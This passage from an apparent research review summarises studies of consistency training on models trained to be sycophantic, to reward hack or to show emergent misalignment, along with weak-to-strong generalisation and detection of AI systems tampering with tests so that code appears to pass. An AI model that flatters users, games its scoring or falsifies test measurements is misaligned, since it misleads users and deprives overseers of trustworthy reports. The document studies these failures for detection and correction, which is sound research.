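*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models first trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, the paper used arithmetic problems in which a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. In the training data, the user was always right and the model always agreed, so the data fit both the rule "agree if the arithmetic is correct" and the rule "always agree." The test used wrong proposals, such as 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

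A second group of models learned a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, where a mention of the ambience went with a higher rating in training and a lower one in the test. The other two groups learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad advice). Consistency training affected the four behaviours differently:

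| Behaviour | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 25% |
| Spurious correlation in reviews | 50% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |

The first two results fit the impossibility argument for complete correlation. A model's own answers contain no outside information about which rule is right, so a model that always agrees with the user generates more training examples of agreeing. In this respect, consistency training is the opposite of DivDis and ACE, which use unlabelled inputs to find a second rule.

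Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a behaviour is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. How the methods select or revise answers also seems to matter, because training on the model's plain answers barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 percentage points), while training on revised answers increased it by 7.8 points.

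The starting model also made a large difference. In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier studies found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but they started from models whose answers were usually not sycophantic.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

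If people can't reliably judge a capable model's answers, they are in a similar position to a weak model teaching a stronger one. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a small teacher model trains on labelled data and then labels new inputs for a larger student model. The student is often more accurate than its teacher.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses when this works if the teacher's labelled data and the unlabelled data both have a minority group. The group's share is η_ℓ in the labelled data and η_u in the unlabelled data. In the paper's model, teacher and student can both represent the correct rule, but the student separates the core feature from the group feature more cleanly and needs less data to learn the rule.

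If the two minority shares are equal, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough of the teacher's labels. If they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. For a teacher trained on data with a 5% minority share, this squared difference is 0.0025 if the unlabelled set has a 10% minority share and 0.2025 if the set is balanced.

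A balanced unlabelled set, which suited DivDis, may therefore be a poor choice when a biased teacher labels it. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the inputs where it is most confident. This needs no group labels and improved results on benchmarks such as Waterbirds across ten teacher-student pairs.

The theory assumes that the teacher's training labels contain only random errors. A judge who consistently prefers appealing answers makes systematic errors, so the guarantee does not cover the case that matters most for human feedback.

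### Falsified measurements

Developers can also judge an AI system by measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A program may pass because it works or because the system has tampered with the tests. If nobody has tampered with the measurements in the training data, good measurements always coincide with good outcomes in that data.

Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on a benchmark for detecting such tampering. ACE did better than the baselines with small models but not as well as the best existing detector. The test resembles the language-model problem more closely than Waterbirds does, but it requires unlabelled cases in which tampering has already occurred.

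### Model size

The evidence for tie training on language models comes from models with one and four billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and from correlations that the experimenters created. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves larger models and natural preference data to future work.

Africa and Mani used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but ran each condition only once at 70 billion. In those exploratory runs, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in the smaller models. An effect measured on a small model may therefore reverse in a larger one.
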